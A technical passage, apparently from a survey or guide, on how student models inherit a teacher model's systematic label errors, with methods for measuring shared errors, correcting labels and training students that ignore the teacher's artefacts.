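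A high kappa doesn't prove that one model copied another. The highest value Geirhos and colleagues found in a test on line drawings was 0.79, between two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. Both were trained on ImageNet, but neither was trained on the other's outputs. The researchers point out that similar errors are necessary for two models to share a strategy, but not sufficient.

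Hard items can also raise kappa. Suppose two independent models are always right on the same 80% of items and right half the time on the remaining 20%. Both are 90% accurate, and they agree on 90% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.44 without any copying.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for this by estimating each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This removed much of the excess agreement found in earlier comparisons of language models, and for some pairs made it slightly negative. But the correction can hide real dependence if all the models used to estimate difficulty are alike. When the researchers used only random forests, which combine many decision trees, the forests' errors seemed unrelated until other kinds of model were added. A tester should therefore estimate difficulty from a varied set of models, or compare the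 student's kappa with its twin's.

Kappa can also be low despite copying when the teacher and student differ in accuracy. If the teacher is 90% accurate and the student 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.62, even if the student is wrong on every item the teacher gets wrong. Small samples also make kappa uncertain. Even with 400 items, Klein and colleagues find that the 95% interval spans about 0.2. To calculate it, they draw 400 items at random with replacement, recompute kappa, repeat this many times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

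Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA that avoids this and uses the models' probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has k options, the expected agreement is

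expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

The last step is the same as for kappa. In the example above, suppose that each question has four options and both models are always certain. If the student gives the same wrong answer as the teacher on all 70 questions they both get wrong, CAPA is 0.68. If it does so on only 35 of them, CAPA is 0.49. Error consistency is 0.67 in both cases.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. A high CAPA is therefore weak evidence that a capable student copied. It can still matter for scoring, because nine language models gave higher scores to the answers of models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

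None of these measures works directly on longer texts. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the overall similarity of the texts worked hardly better than guessing. Comparing common sequences of parts of speech identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a student can write like its teacher without repeating its mistakes, so a match is evidence only of where the student's training text came from.

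### A model that sees only the cue

If copying seems likely, a tester can next check a particular cue by training a small model on that cue alone and measuring how well the model predicts the labels.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences, but a simple classifier given only the second was right on 67% of the SNLI dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues, such as "nobody" in contradictions.

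These clues inflated the scores of full models. One of the best models at the time correctly labelled 93.4% of the items that the one-sentence classifier got right, but 72.7% of the rest. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applies the same check to ten datasets and recommends including it in reports on future datasets.

Language models leave stronger clues than people do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), three language models wrote new second sentences following the same instructions as the human writers. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier given only those sentences, with one column for each test set.

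| Trained on sentences by | People | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Many clues also worked across model families, so generating the data with a different family would not necessarily remove them.

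Gururangan and colleagues note that these clues do not make any individual label wrong. To investigate a teacher's errors, a tester has to train the cue-only model on the teacher's labels, then test it on gold items that the teacher got wrong. In the star-and-moon task, the model would receive only the shape's position. If it predicts most of the teacher's wrong labels, position probably explains them. High accuracy on the other items could simply mean that position also helps predict the right answer.

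The cue-only model can give a false alarm when the labels contain a cue that the student ignores, because its result shows only what a student could have learned.

A check that uses only part of the input can miss a clue that lies in a combination of inputs. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, illustrate this with code words. If A in the first sentence means "implies" when B is in the second, but "contradicts" when F is, neither sentence reveals the label on its own. The problem also arises in real data such as SNLI, where a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, an apparently useless word, raised this to 74.6%, and the model got 15% of the items that the check had classed as hard right.

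### Changing the cue and keeping the right answer

A tester can find out whether the student uses a cue by changing the cue without changing the right answer. In the star-and-moon task, the tester would move a moon from the top left of the picture to the top right. A student that relies on shape will still answer "moon", while one that has learned the position rule will switch to "star".

The student might also change its answer because it is sensitive to any edit. The tester therefore needs a control, such as moving the moon the same distance within an area where the teacher's labels don't depend on position. If the student changes its answer on 60 of 200 pictures after the cue edit and on 10 after the control edit, the cue accounts for a change on about 25% of the pictures. Comparing this figure with the twin's shows how much of the reliance came from the teacher's labels.

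The reverse test, which keeps the cue and changes the right answer, also helps. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took sentence pairs that a model could label correctly from limited clues. For half of their 600 examples, they rewrote the first sentence and kept the second. In one pair, the second sentence described a girl riding her ox in a desert. The first originally placed her in a green field, contradicting the second, and the edited version placed her in the Sahara. One researcher made the edits, and another checked the new labels without seeing the intended answers.

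The language model RoBERTa had trained on the unedited dataset, where the second sentence alone was enough for 70% accuracy. For all but one type of edit, it gave the new right answer on at least 75% of the edited examples. The exception was pairs whose label changed from "neither" to "implies". It was right on only 42% of these, so it may still have relied on clues in their second sentences. It would therefore have been mostly wrong to conclude from the cue-only check that this model relied on the second sentence alone.

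*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applies editing tests to more tasks and to language models that learn from examples in the prompt. It finds that reliance on part of the input varies with the task and the data, so a student needs to be tested on the task it will perform.

An editing test gives a false alarm if the edit changes the right answer or creates an input unlike anything the student has seen. People who don't know the intended answer should check a sample of the edits. The test can also miss a shortcut if a second cue survives the edit. For example, a student that relies on negative words may keep its answer if someone removes "nobody" from a sentence but leaves "nothing". Counting only changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a fall in confidence from 99% to 55%, so the tester should also record the student's probabilities.

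### Clean labels and the student's features

Even when an editing test confirms that the student uses a shortcut, the right answer may still be recoverable from its internal features. A tester can measure the features' predictive power by training a linear model to predict clean labels from them and testing it on fresh items.

Three results are worth comparing: the student's own accuracy, the linear model's accuracy on the student's features, and the linear model's accuracy on the twin's features. These illustrative figures are for items on which the teacher was wrong:

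| Student's own answers | Linear model on its features | Linear model on the twin's features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 85% | The features survive, but the student's final layer uses them badly. |
| 20% | 30% | 85% | The student has lost the features or stores them in a form that a linear model can't use. |
| 20% | 30% | 35% | The items are hard for this architecture even with gold labels. |

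The clean sample used to fit the linear model should include items where the cue and the right answer disagree. If every moon in the sample is at the top left, the linear model can learn position instead of shape. It will then do badly on moons elsewhere, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the student has lost the features for shape. The tester can also make this mistake if the sample is too small or the useful features are in an earlier layer than the one tested.

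The check can miss damage when the student's features were already good before training on the teacher's labels, as they were in the untrained DeepSet. The tester should therefore also fit a linear model to the features the student produces with its starting weights, to see whether training improved or damaged the features.

A linear model that is more accurate than the student may still share errors with the teacher. Gorbett and colleagues compared the text answers of 15 open language models with linear models fitted to their internal activations. The share of false statements that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% with the text answers to 9.1% with the linear models. But the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.28 for the linear models and 0.25 for the text answers, so the improvement came from higher accuracy, not more independent errors.

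Their formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept a share q of the false statements and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share they both accept is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If the correlation ρ stays at 0.25, halving q from 10% to 5% cuts the shared errors from 3.3% to 1.4%. A tester should therefore also measure the linear model's error-copy rate after fitting it.

### Which cues each architecture prefers

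Editing tests can also show whether some architectures rely on a cue more than others. In the 2025 vision study by Suhail and Sethi, transformers relied most on the white patch, plain networks less and convolutional networks least. The order was the same for handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and whether the researchers measured the fall in accuracy or the increase in loss. Longer training made the networks rely more on the patch.

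The agreement between the four datasets is encouraging, but they all contain small pictures and were tested with the same cue, the position of a bright patch. The results therefore support a ranking for that cue, not for shortcuts in general. Convolutional networks have difficulty using position, while a vision transformer divides the picture into patches, which may make a white square in a particular place easy to use. Differences in the models' size or tuning could also affect the gaps between them.

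CIFAR-Easy gives some independent support for ranking plain networks above convolutional ones here, although position was the task there and not the shortcut.

The order could be different if the cue were texture. Geirhos and colleagues describe how standard image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a local pattern, which small convolutional filters can detect easily, so a convolutional network that resists position cues may not resist texture cues. A fair comparison would train all three architectures on the same pictures with a texture cue, then swap the textures in the test.

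Switching from one convolutional design to another may change a network's errors little. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks. Pairs from the same design family made somewhat more similar errors, but similarity was also high across families. CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed signals back into the network, had a kappa of 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These networks had all trained on ImageNet, so shared data may explain part of the similarity.

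A preliminary analysis of language models by Goel and colleagues also suggests that a new architecture may not be enough. They found that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not make models' errors much more diverse. A developer choosing between students can compare them most usefully by training each one on the teacher's labels and running the same editing test on all of them, using the cue that best predicts the teacher's mistakes.

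## Correcting the labels before training

Once a tester knows which errors a teacher makes, the most direct remedy is to correct the labels before training any student on them. Experts can label everything from scratch, edit the teacher's output or relabel only the items most likely to be wrong. Developers can also combine labels from several teachers. The cheaper methods tend to leave more of the systematic errors that can favour one architecture.

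| Method | Main cost | Errors it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | Expert time on every item | All of the teacher's | The experts' own |
| Editing the teacher's output | Less expert time, but still on every item | Those an editor notices | Plausible ones |
| Relabelling a targeted subset | Expert time on the chosen items | Those in the subset | Those outside it |
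| Combining several teachers | Computing time | Those that most of the teachers avoid | Those that most of them share |

The accuracy of labels made from scratch depends on who makes them. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares labels for names in news articles. The original expert labels had an error rate of 5.5%, while a majority vote among cheaper crowd workers had 36.6%. Even a perfect way of combining the same workers' labels would have left 15.3%. Human errors can also follow patterns, but they don't come from a network whose architecture a student model might share.

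Editing is quicker, but editors tend to accept plausible mistakes. As a result, two parsers scored several points higher on labels edited from their own output. But when several answers are valid, an editor may rightly keep one they would not have chosen. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) points out that verifying a model's output is a very different task from checking whether it matches a label someone made independently.

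Relabelling a subset works best when the errors are concentrated. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed 400,000 scanned documents from a legal archive. They first had to write category definitions because the original release had none. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Each of the 16 categories has 25,000 documents, so reviewing only the letters would have found nearly a fifth of all the errors by checking a sixteenth of the documents.

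### Why the teachers' independence matters

Asking the same teacher for fresh labels, which helped against teacher hacking, does not correct its systematic errors. A second and third teacher might. Suppose three teachers are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

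The majority is therefore wrong on at most 2.8% of items. (With more than two possible answers, two wrong teachers may disagree and leave no majority.) But if all three make the same mistakes on the same items, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

Most real teachers fall between these extremes. If e is each teacher's error rate and ρ is the correlation between any two teachers' errors, the chance that a given pair are both wrong is

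A = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The chance that all three are wrong requires a further assumption. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives each item its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The chance that all three are wrong is then

B = A × (e + ρ(2 − e)) / (1 + ρ)

At least two are wrong with probability 3A − 2B, because adding up the three pairs counts the all-wrong case three times. For teachers with a 10% error rate, this gives:

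| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong on at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 6.2% |
| 0.4 | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.2 between models' errors removes almost half the benefit of voting. In the data reported in *Unanimously Bullish*, where Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same shares and dates, the correlation was 0.96. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

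### How independent real teachers are

Three models from one family may share training data, a design and even starting weights, so taking a vote among them can be much like using a single teacher. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of them probably built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same answer on 99.9% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

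Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the independence of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, and the gold labels were the majority views of 100 people. The number of effective votes among k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a φ of 0.391 amount to 2.18 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different families, only slightly below the figure of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model was right on 84.2% and the majority on 77.7%. Many of these items also divide people, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models amounted to only 2.67 independent votes.

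Different architectures trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, because the data may lack the information needed to tell two classes apart. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model, including a transformer, convolutional networks and a random forest, to identify land cover in an aerial image. In one training run, all ten were wrong on 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels, and 83% of their wrong answers on those pixels confused one particular class with another. All ten missed 1,156 of those pixels in all five runs. The models differed widely in overall accuracy, but no vote among them could have corrected those pixels.

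Changing the training data may do more to make models' errors independent than changing the architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two different convolutional networks trained on ImageNet made more similar errors than two copies of one network trained on different versions of the pictures. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), changing the architecture had about as little effect on which ImageNet pictures a network got wrong as random variation in the hardware. Model size may matter too. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), small vision models of similar size but different architecture made more similar errors than models of one architecture at different sizes, though the comparison covers only two architectures.

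A more independent teacher helps only if the voting rule gives it enough influence. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared language models such as GPT and Llama with RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on human labels for each task. In two tasks, pairs of the larger models shared on average 52% and 63% of their combined errors, while pairs of one larger model and RoBERTa shared only 24% and 27%. Five of the larger models all mislabelled the civility of 298 tweets. RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly, but a simple vote would have chosen the wrong label for all of them.

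Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend comparing the combined labels with the best single model's labels on a gold sample, and combining only if it helps. More elaborate voting rules may not make much difference. Kohli tried both weighting models by accuracy and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates from its pattern of agreement with the others. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and a majority vote of independent models.

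Disagreement among the teachers can still help to choose items for relabelling. In Kohli's main test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, including about 251 of the 280 that the majority labelled wrongly. Experts who relabelled only those 681 items would have reached about 90% of the errors, but with more than two-thirds of the work of labelling everything. They would have missed the other 29 errors, on which all nine models agreed.

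### Silencer's correction procedure

In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues traced most of the advantage that models have on their own tests to wrong labels in the answer keys. They also developed a procedure for removing that advantage, in which several models each write a test:

1. **Merge the question attributes.** Each model lists attributes for the questions, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every model then reads all the lists, merges the best entries into one and writes questions from the merged list. This reduces the bias towards subjects it favours.
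2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A model chosen at random rewords each question without changing its meaning, so that a test no longer has a single style.
3. **Calibrate the labels.** All the models answer the reworded question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on a final label.
4. **Weight the sources.** The procedure gives each test a weight according to how well its results match the combined results, then draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

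The weights in step 4 start out equal. The procedure averages each model's relative scores across the tests, using the current weights. For each test, it then calculates the correlation between the models' scores on that test and these averages. The test's new weight is this correlation, or a value close to zero if the correlation is negative. The procedure rescales the weights to add up to 1 and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

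Yuan and colleagues evaluated the result by correlating models' scores on the generated tests with their scores on human-made ones. Across three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The procedure used about 30% more tokens. The results for one mathematics experiment show how much each step contributed.

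| Steps applied | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Merged attributes only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Of the first three steps, calibrating the labels improved the correlation most. But combining the tests improved it more and accounted for most of the fall in self-bias. Combining the tests does not correct any labels, but it dilutes each model's advantage because each model wrote only some of the questions in the combined test.

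Calibration raised label accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. More than a tenth of the labels were still wrong, so the procedure is more useful for comparing models than for making training labels.

### Whether the ensemble can stand in for the truth

The weighting step treats the combined results as a substitute for a human-made test. That is reasonable if the models' biases differ enough to cancel out, but related models can outvote a fair one. Suppose models A and B are related and their tests favour them both, while model C's test is fair. These are the relative scores, where 1 is average:

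| Test written by | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With equal weights, the averages are 1.07, 1.03 and 0.90. The tests by A and B each correlate with these averages at 0.98, but C's test correlates at −0.76, so its weight drops almost to zero. The final combination ranks C last, although the only fair test ranks it first.

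Yuan and colleagues checked how well the weights tracked each test's real self-bias, which they measured against human-made tests. The correlation was 0.948 with seven models writing tests, but only 0.453 with three. With three, self-bias was 0.031 when the tests were combined equally and 0.030 when they were weighted. Three of the seven models were Qwen models or built on one, so the method can still work when some models are related, if there are enough other sources. A developer with only a few teachers would do better to combine them equally and check the result against gold labels.

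### Telling the network where each label came from

Developers with labels from several sources can also keep them separate and give the network the source of each label as an input. *That Label's Got Style* (Zepf, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) does this for segmentation. One of its datasets contains pictures of skin lesions with three styles of outline. Experts supervised a semi-automated tool to make tight outlines, reviewed smoother ones from a fully automated algorithm, and drew loose polygons by hand.

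An ordinary network learns a mixture of these styles. Zepf and colleagues gave the network an extra input, a code for the style of each training label, so it learned how the outline depends on both the picture and the style. The user can then choose a style when segmenting a new picture. The table shows how many pixels larger the predicted areas were than the tight outlines for one type of network.

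| Training | Skin lesions | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| All styles, with no style code | 6,019 | 370 |
| Tight outlines only | 4,879 | 584 |
| All styles, with a style code | 311 | 43 |

The network with the style code also did better than one trained only on the tight outlines, probably because it had more examples to learn from. These averages overstate the improvement, since areas that are too large cancel out those that are too small. For the cell pictures, the differences varied about as much with the style code (a standard deviation of 417 pixels) as without it (402). For the skin lesions, the preferred style was also partly machine-made, so conditioning on it would preserve any systematic error in the tool that produced it.

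In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 pictures of celebrities' faces and shrank the labelled outlines in some or all of the women's pictures. They left the men's outlines unchanged, so the men's labels were cleaner. Their network scales and shifts its internal features by amounts that depend on the group. After training, it uses the men's settings for everyone, so it draws women's outlines in the style it learned from the men's.

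They measured accuracy as the overlap with the original outlines, meaning the pixels in both outlines as a share of the pixels in either.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Training | Average overlap | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ordinary | 93.1% | 5.5 points |
| 50% | Conditioned on group | 96.8% | 0.5 points |
| 100% | Ordinary | 82.5% | 21.0 points |
| 100% | Conditioned on group | 89.0% | 8.9 points |

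Two standard methods for handling random label noise left the gap at about 21 points when all the women's outlines were too small. On cell images, where the two styles differed by only about 4% of pixels, conditioning reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 3.6.

The method depends on choosing the right reference group. When the software chose the group that the network learned more easily, the gap in the hardest test fell only to 16.1 points. A group may be easier to learn only because its pictures are easier. If every group has biased labels, conditioning reproduces the bias.

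A developer could correct a teacher's errors by using the label's source in place of the person's group, with gold labels as the reference. This requires a record of which labels are gold. The gold labels should also cover the same range of inputs as the silver ones, or the network can't separate the effect of the source from differences between the inputs.

### When automatic detection of wrong labels fails

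Without such a record, software can search for labels that look wrong. In active label correction, which *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) describes, the software repeatedly selects likely errors for experts to review. A common way to find them is **confident learning**:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part and have it predict the labels for that part, then repeat this for every part.
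2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class on the items labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an item if the model's probability for a *different* class is above that class's threshold.

For example, when the model gives pictures labelled "moon" an average probability of 0.8 for "moon", the method flags a picture labelled "star" if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 for "moon".

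Confident learning works well on many kinds of error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with random errors and with real human errors. It ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one in 97% to nearly 100% of cases. However, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that, in avoiding false alarms, the method can miss many errors.

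Detection fails when the detector learns the teacher's bias. Suppose a teacher labels every moon at the top right as a star, and a fully connected detector is trained on these labels. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every part contains the same error. For a top-right moon outside its training data, the detector confidently predicts "star", which matches the teacher's label, so the method accepts the label as correct. If an expert had labelled a few of those moons correctly, the method would probably flag the expert's labels. A convolutional detector would be more likely to find the errors, because it learns the position rule less easily.

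*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) finds that models that resist artificial label noise do not similarly resist human errors. Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) warns that error detection is less effective when the model and the annotators consistently misread the same kinds of item.

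Parikh and colleagues saw detection weaken in this way when they applied confident learning to the face pictures. It flagged 86.4 million pixels as wrongly left out of an outline when half of the women's outlines were shrunk, but only 26.9 million when all of them were. The model had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so its predictions no longer differed from the labels.

A developer can test a detector on gold items by counting how many of the teacher's known errors it flags. Experts should also review a random sample of the labels it doesn't flag. If they find that 24 of 300 such labels are wrong, then about 8% of all unflagged labels are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points.

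## Training a student that does not rely on the artefact

Some wrong labels will remain after any practical expert check, but a developer can still try to train a student that ignores the artefact in them. Most methods for this come from research on ordinary shortcuts, where the labels are right and only the cue is misleading. Several of these methods give extra weight to items on which a model disagrees with the label, but when the labels come from a teacher model, the disagreeing model is often right about those items.

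### Just Train Twice

The method called Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the training items on which its answer differs from the label. This is the error set.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with the error set repeated many times.

Giving extra weight to the items a first model gets wrong makes sense if the labels are right. A first model that relies on grass to recognise cows will misclassify a cow on a beach, so the error set will contain many items on which the shortcut fails. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents this as a way to avoid recording the cue for every training item. But the method still needs a validation set that either represents the harder conditions or records the cue. A machine-labelled validation set would favour settings that make the student copy its teacher.

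Suppose that the first model is Student B from the worked example of a reversed ranking, and that it does as well on the training items as on the test items. It disagrees with 100 of the 1,000 labels. Student B is wrong in 20 of these cases, and the teacher is wrong in the other 80. If the developer repeats the error set 20 times, the second model is trained on 1,600 copies of the teacher's mistakes and only 400 copies of useful corrections.

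Student A is less accurate but would produce a better error set, because only 20 of the 60 labels it disagrees with are the teacher's mistakes. If the first model were never wrong, its error set would contain only the teacher's mistakes.

In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested JTT on the Waterbirds photographs after flipping some training labels at random. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, fell from 84.6% with no flips to 56.5% with 10% of labels flipped, below the 64.8% that ordinary training reached. With 30% flipped, it was 2.7%, and JTT's second model was right on only 10.7% of all test pictures. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%, so the model had apparently learned to give the opposite of the right answer.

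A loss function that resists label noise does not solve the problem. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains that, in a related two-step method, a noise-resistant first model gives the right answer on mislabelled items, which does not match their labels, so the items end up in the error set.

Oh and colleagues propose a method, END, that repeats the items on which the first model is most uncertain, whether or not it disagrees with the label. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that wrong labels are no more common among the uncertain items than in the data as a whole, but are more common among items with a high loss. END's worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with no labels flipped and 81.8% with 30% flipped.

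Uncertainty is less helpful against a teacher's systematic errors. A model that has learned the position rule confidently labels a moon at the top right as a star, and a model that has learned shape confidently labels it as a moon. END would not select the item in either case, so it would neither reinforce nor correct the mistake.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training items into groups, such as combinations of bird and background, and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. If θ stands for the student's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g, the objective is

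minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

A student that relies on the background does badly on land birds over water, so this small group gets most of the weight. The developer has to know the cue and record it for every training item.

The loss in each group also depends on the labels. Suppose the groups combine an item's true shape with its position, and the teacher labels every moon at the top right as a star. If a student classifies by shape, its predictions match none of the labels in that group, so the group has the highest loss. Group DRO then increases the group's weight until the student classifies those moons as stars. If the loss used gold labels, the same weighting would train the student to classify them as moons.

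Grouping examples by position and the teacher's label doesn't help if the teacher labels every top-right moon as a star, because no top-right moons are then labelled "moon". It can help if the teacher is inconsistent. Suppose the data contain 500 stars and 500 moons at the top right, and the teacher labels 450 of these moons as stars. If nothing else distinguishes the mislabelled moons, ordinary training favours classifying all 500 moons as stars, because that matches most of their labels.

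If the student calls a share q of these moons stars, it disagrees with a share q of the 50 "moon" labels and a share 450(1 − q)/950 of the "star" labels. Group DRO minimises the larger of these two error rates, which is lowest when they are equal, at q = 0.32. The student would therefore copy about a third of the teacher's mistakes instead of all of them.

### Reweighting with a clean reference set

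Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested Group DRO with random label flips and compared it with their own method, POTER. POTER uses a small set of items with clean labels to decide how much each training item should count:

1. Choose clean items on which the cue and the right answer disagree, such as water birds on land.
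2. Use a pretrained network to turn every picture into a list of features.
3. Within each labelled class, calculate the cheapest way to match the training items to the clean ones. This calculation, called optimal transport, gives each training item a score fᵢ, which is high if the item fits the clean set badly or if there are too many items like it.
4. Give each item a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are, and train the student once.

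The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent. The first three rows come from Oh and colleagues and the last two from Jo and colleagues.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
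| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Group DRO does about as well as a method published in 2026 when the labels are correct, but worse than ordinary training when 20% of them are flipped.

Random flips imitate a teacher's errors poorly, but Jo and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which they flipped labels only for birds shown against the less common background for their type. A mislabelled land bird over water, for example, is called a "water bird", as it would be by a teacher that relied on the background. At the highest rate, 60% of the labels in these groups were wrong, which is only about 144 of the 4,795 training labels, or 3%.

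These few patterned errors were enough to ruin KNN-RAD, a method designed for noisy labels. It first corrects each label using the labels of similar pictures, then retrains the network's last layer. As the error rate in the affected groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, because similar pictures often had the same wrong label and comparing them could not reveal the mistake. POTER's worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 78.3%.

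POTER needs more clean labels than its reference set suggests. Cutting that set from 599 pictures to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy by only about one point, but Jo and colleagues still used 1,199 clean validation pictures to choose the settings. The pretrained features must also reflect the difference that the teacher failed to detect. If they represent a moon and a star almost identically, a moon mislabelled as a star will closely match the clean stars. All the image students were ResNet-50s, so the test does not show whether POTER helps some architectures more than others.

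### Training against a cue-only model

A developer who suspects a particular cue can first train a small model on that cue alone, then train the student together with it. This is called a **product of experts**. For each possible answer y, the method multiplies the student's probability s(y) by the cue-only model's probability c(y):

combined probability of y = s(y)c(y) / (sum of s × c over all answers)

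Training adjusts the student so that the two models' combined probability fits the labels, while the cue-only model stays fixed. Learning the cue would do little to improve the fit, because the cue-only model already accounts for the cue. After training, the developer discards the cue-only model and uses the student alone.

This method can work in the right direction even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the cue-only model has learned from the teacher's labels that shapes at the top right are stars, with a probability of 99%. The student sees a moon there and gives "moon" a probability of 90%, but the teacher's label is "star". The combined probability of "star" is

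(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.917

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the student's score has a magnitude of 1 minus this probability, or 0.083. Without the cue-only model it would be 0.9, about eleven times as large. The student can therefore give the right answer and incur little loss. In the other positions, where the teacher is right and stars and moons are equally common, the cue-only model gives each answer a probability of 50%, so it doesn't weaken the training signal for shape.

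This works only if the cue-only model learns from the teacher's labels. If it learned from gold labels, position would not help it predict the shape, and the pull towards the wrong answer would return to 0.9.

A trained network may not follow this calculation exactly. The remaining pull is small but could add up over a long training run. Another danger is giving the cue-only model too much information. If it sees a blurred picture instead of just the position, it may also predict many of the correct labels, and the student will then learn less from those labels. The developer also needs gold labels to judge the result.

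### DivideMix and its threshold

DivideMix is a method for noisy labels that needs neither gold labels nor a suspected cue. It uses two networks and repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Calculate each item's loss and separate the items into a low-loss group and a high-loss group.
2. Treat the labels of the low-loss group as correct.
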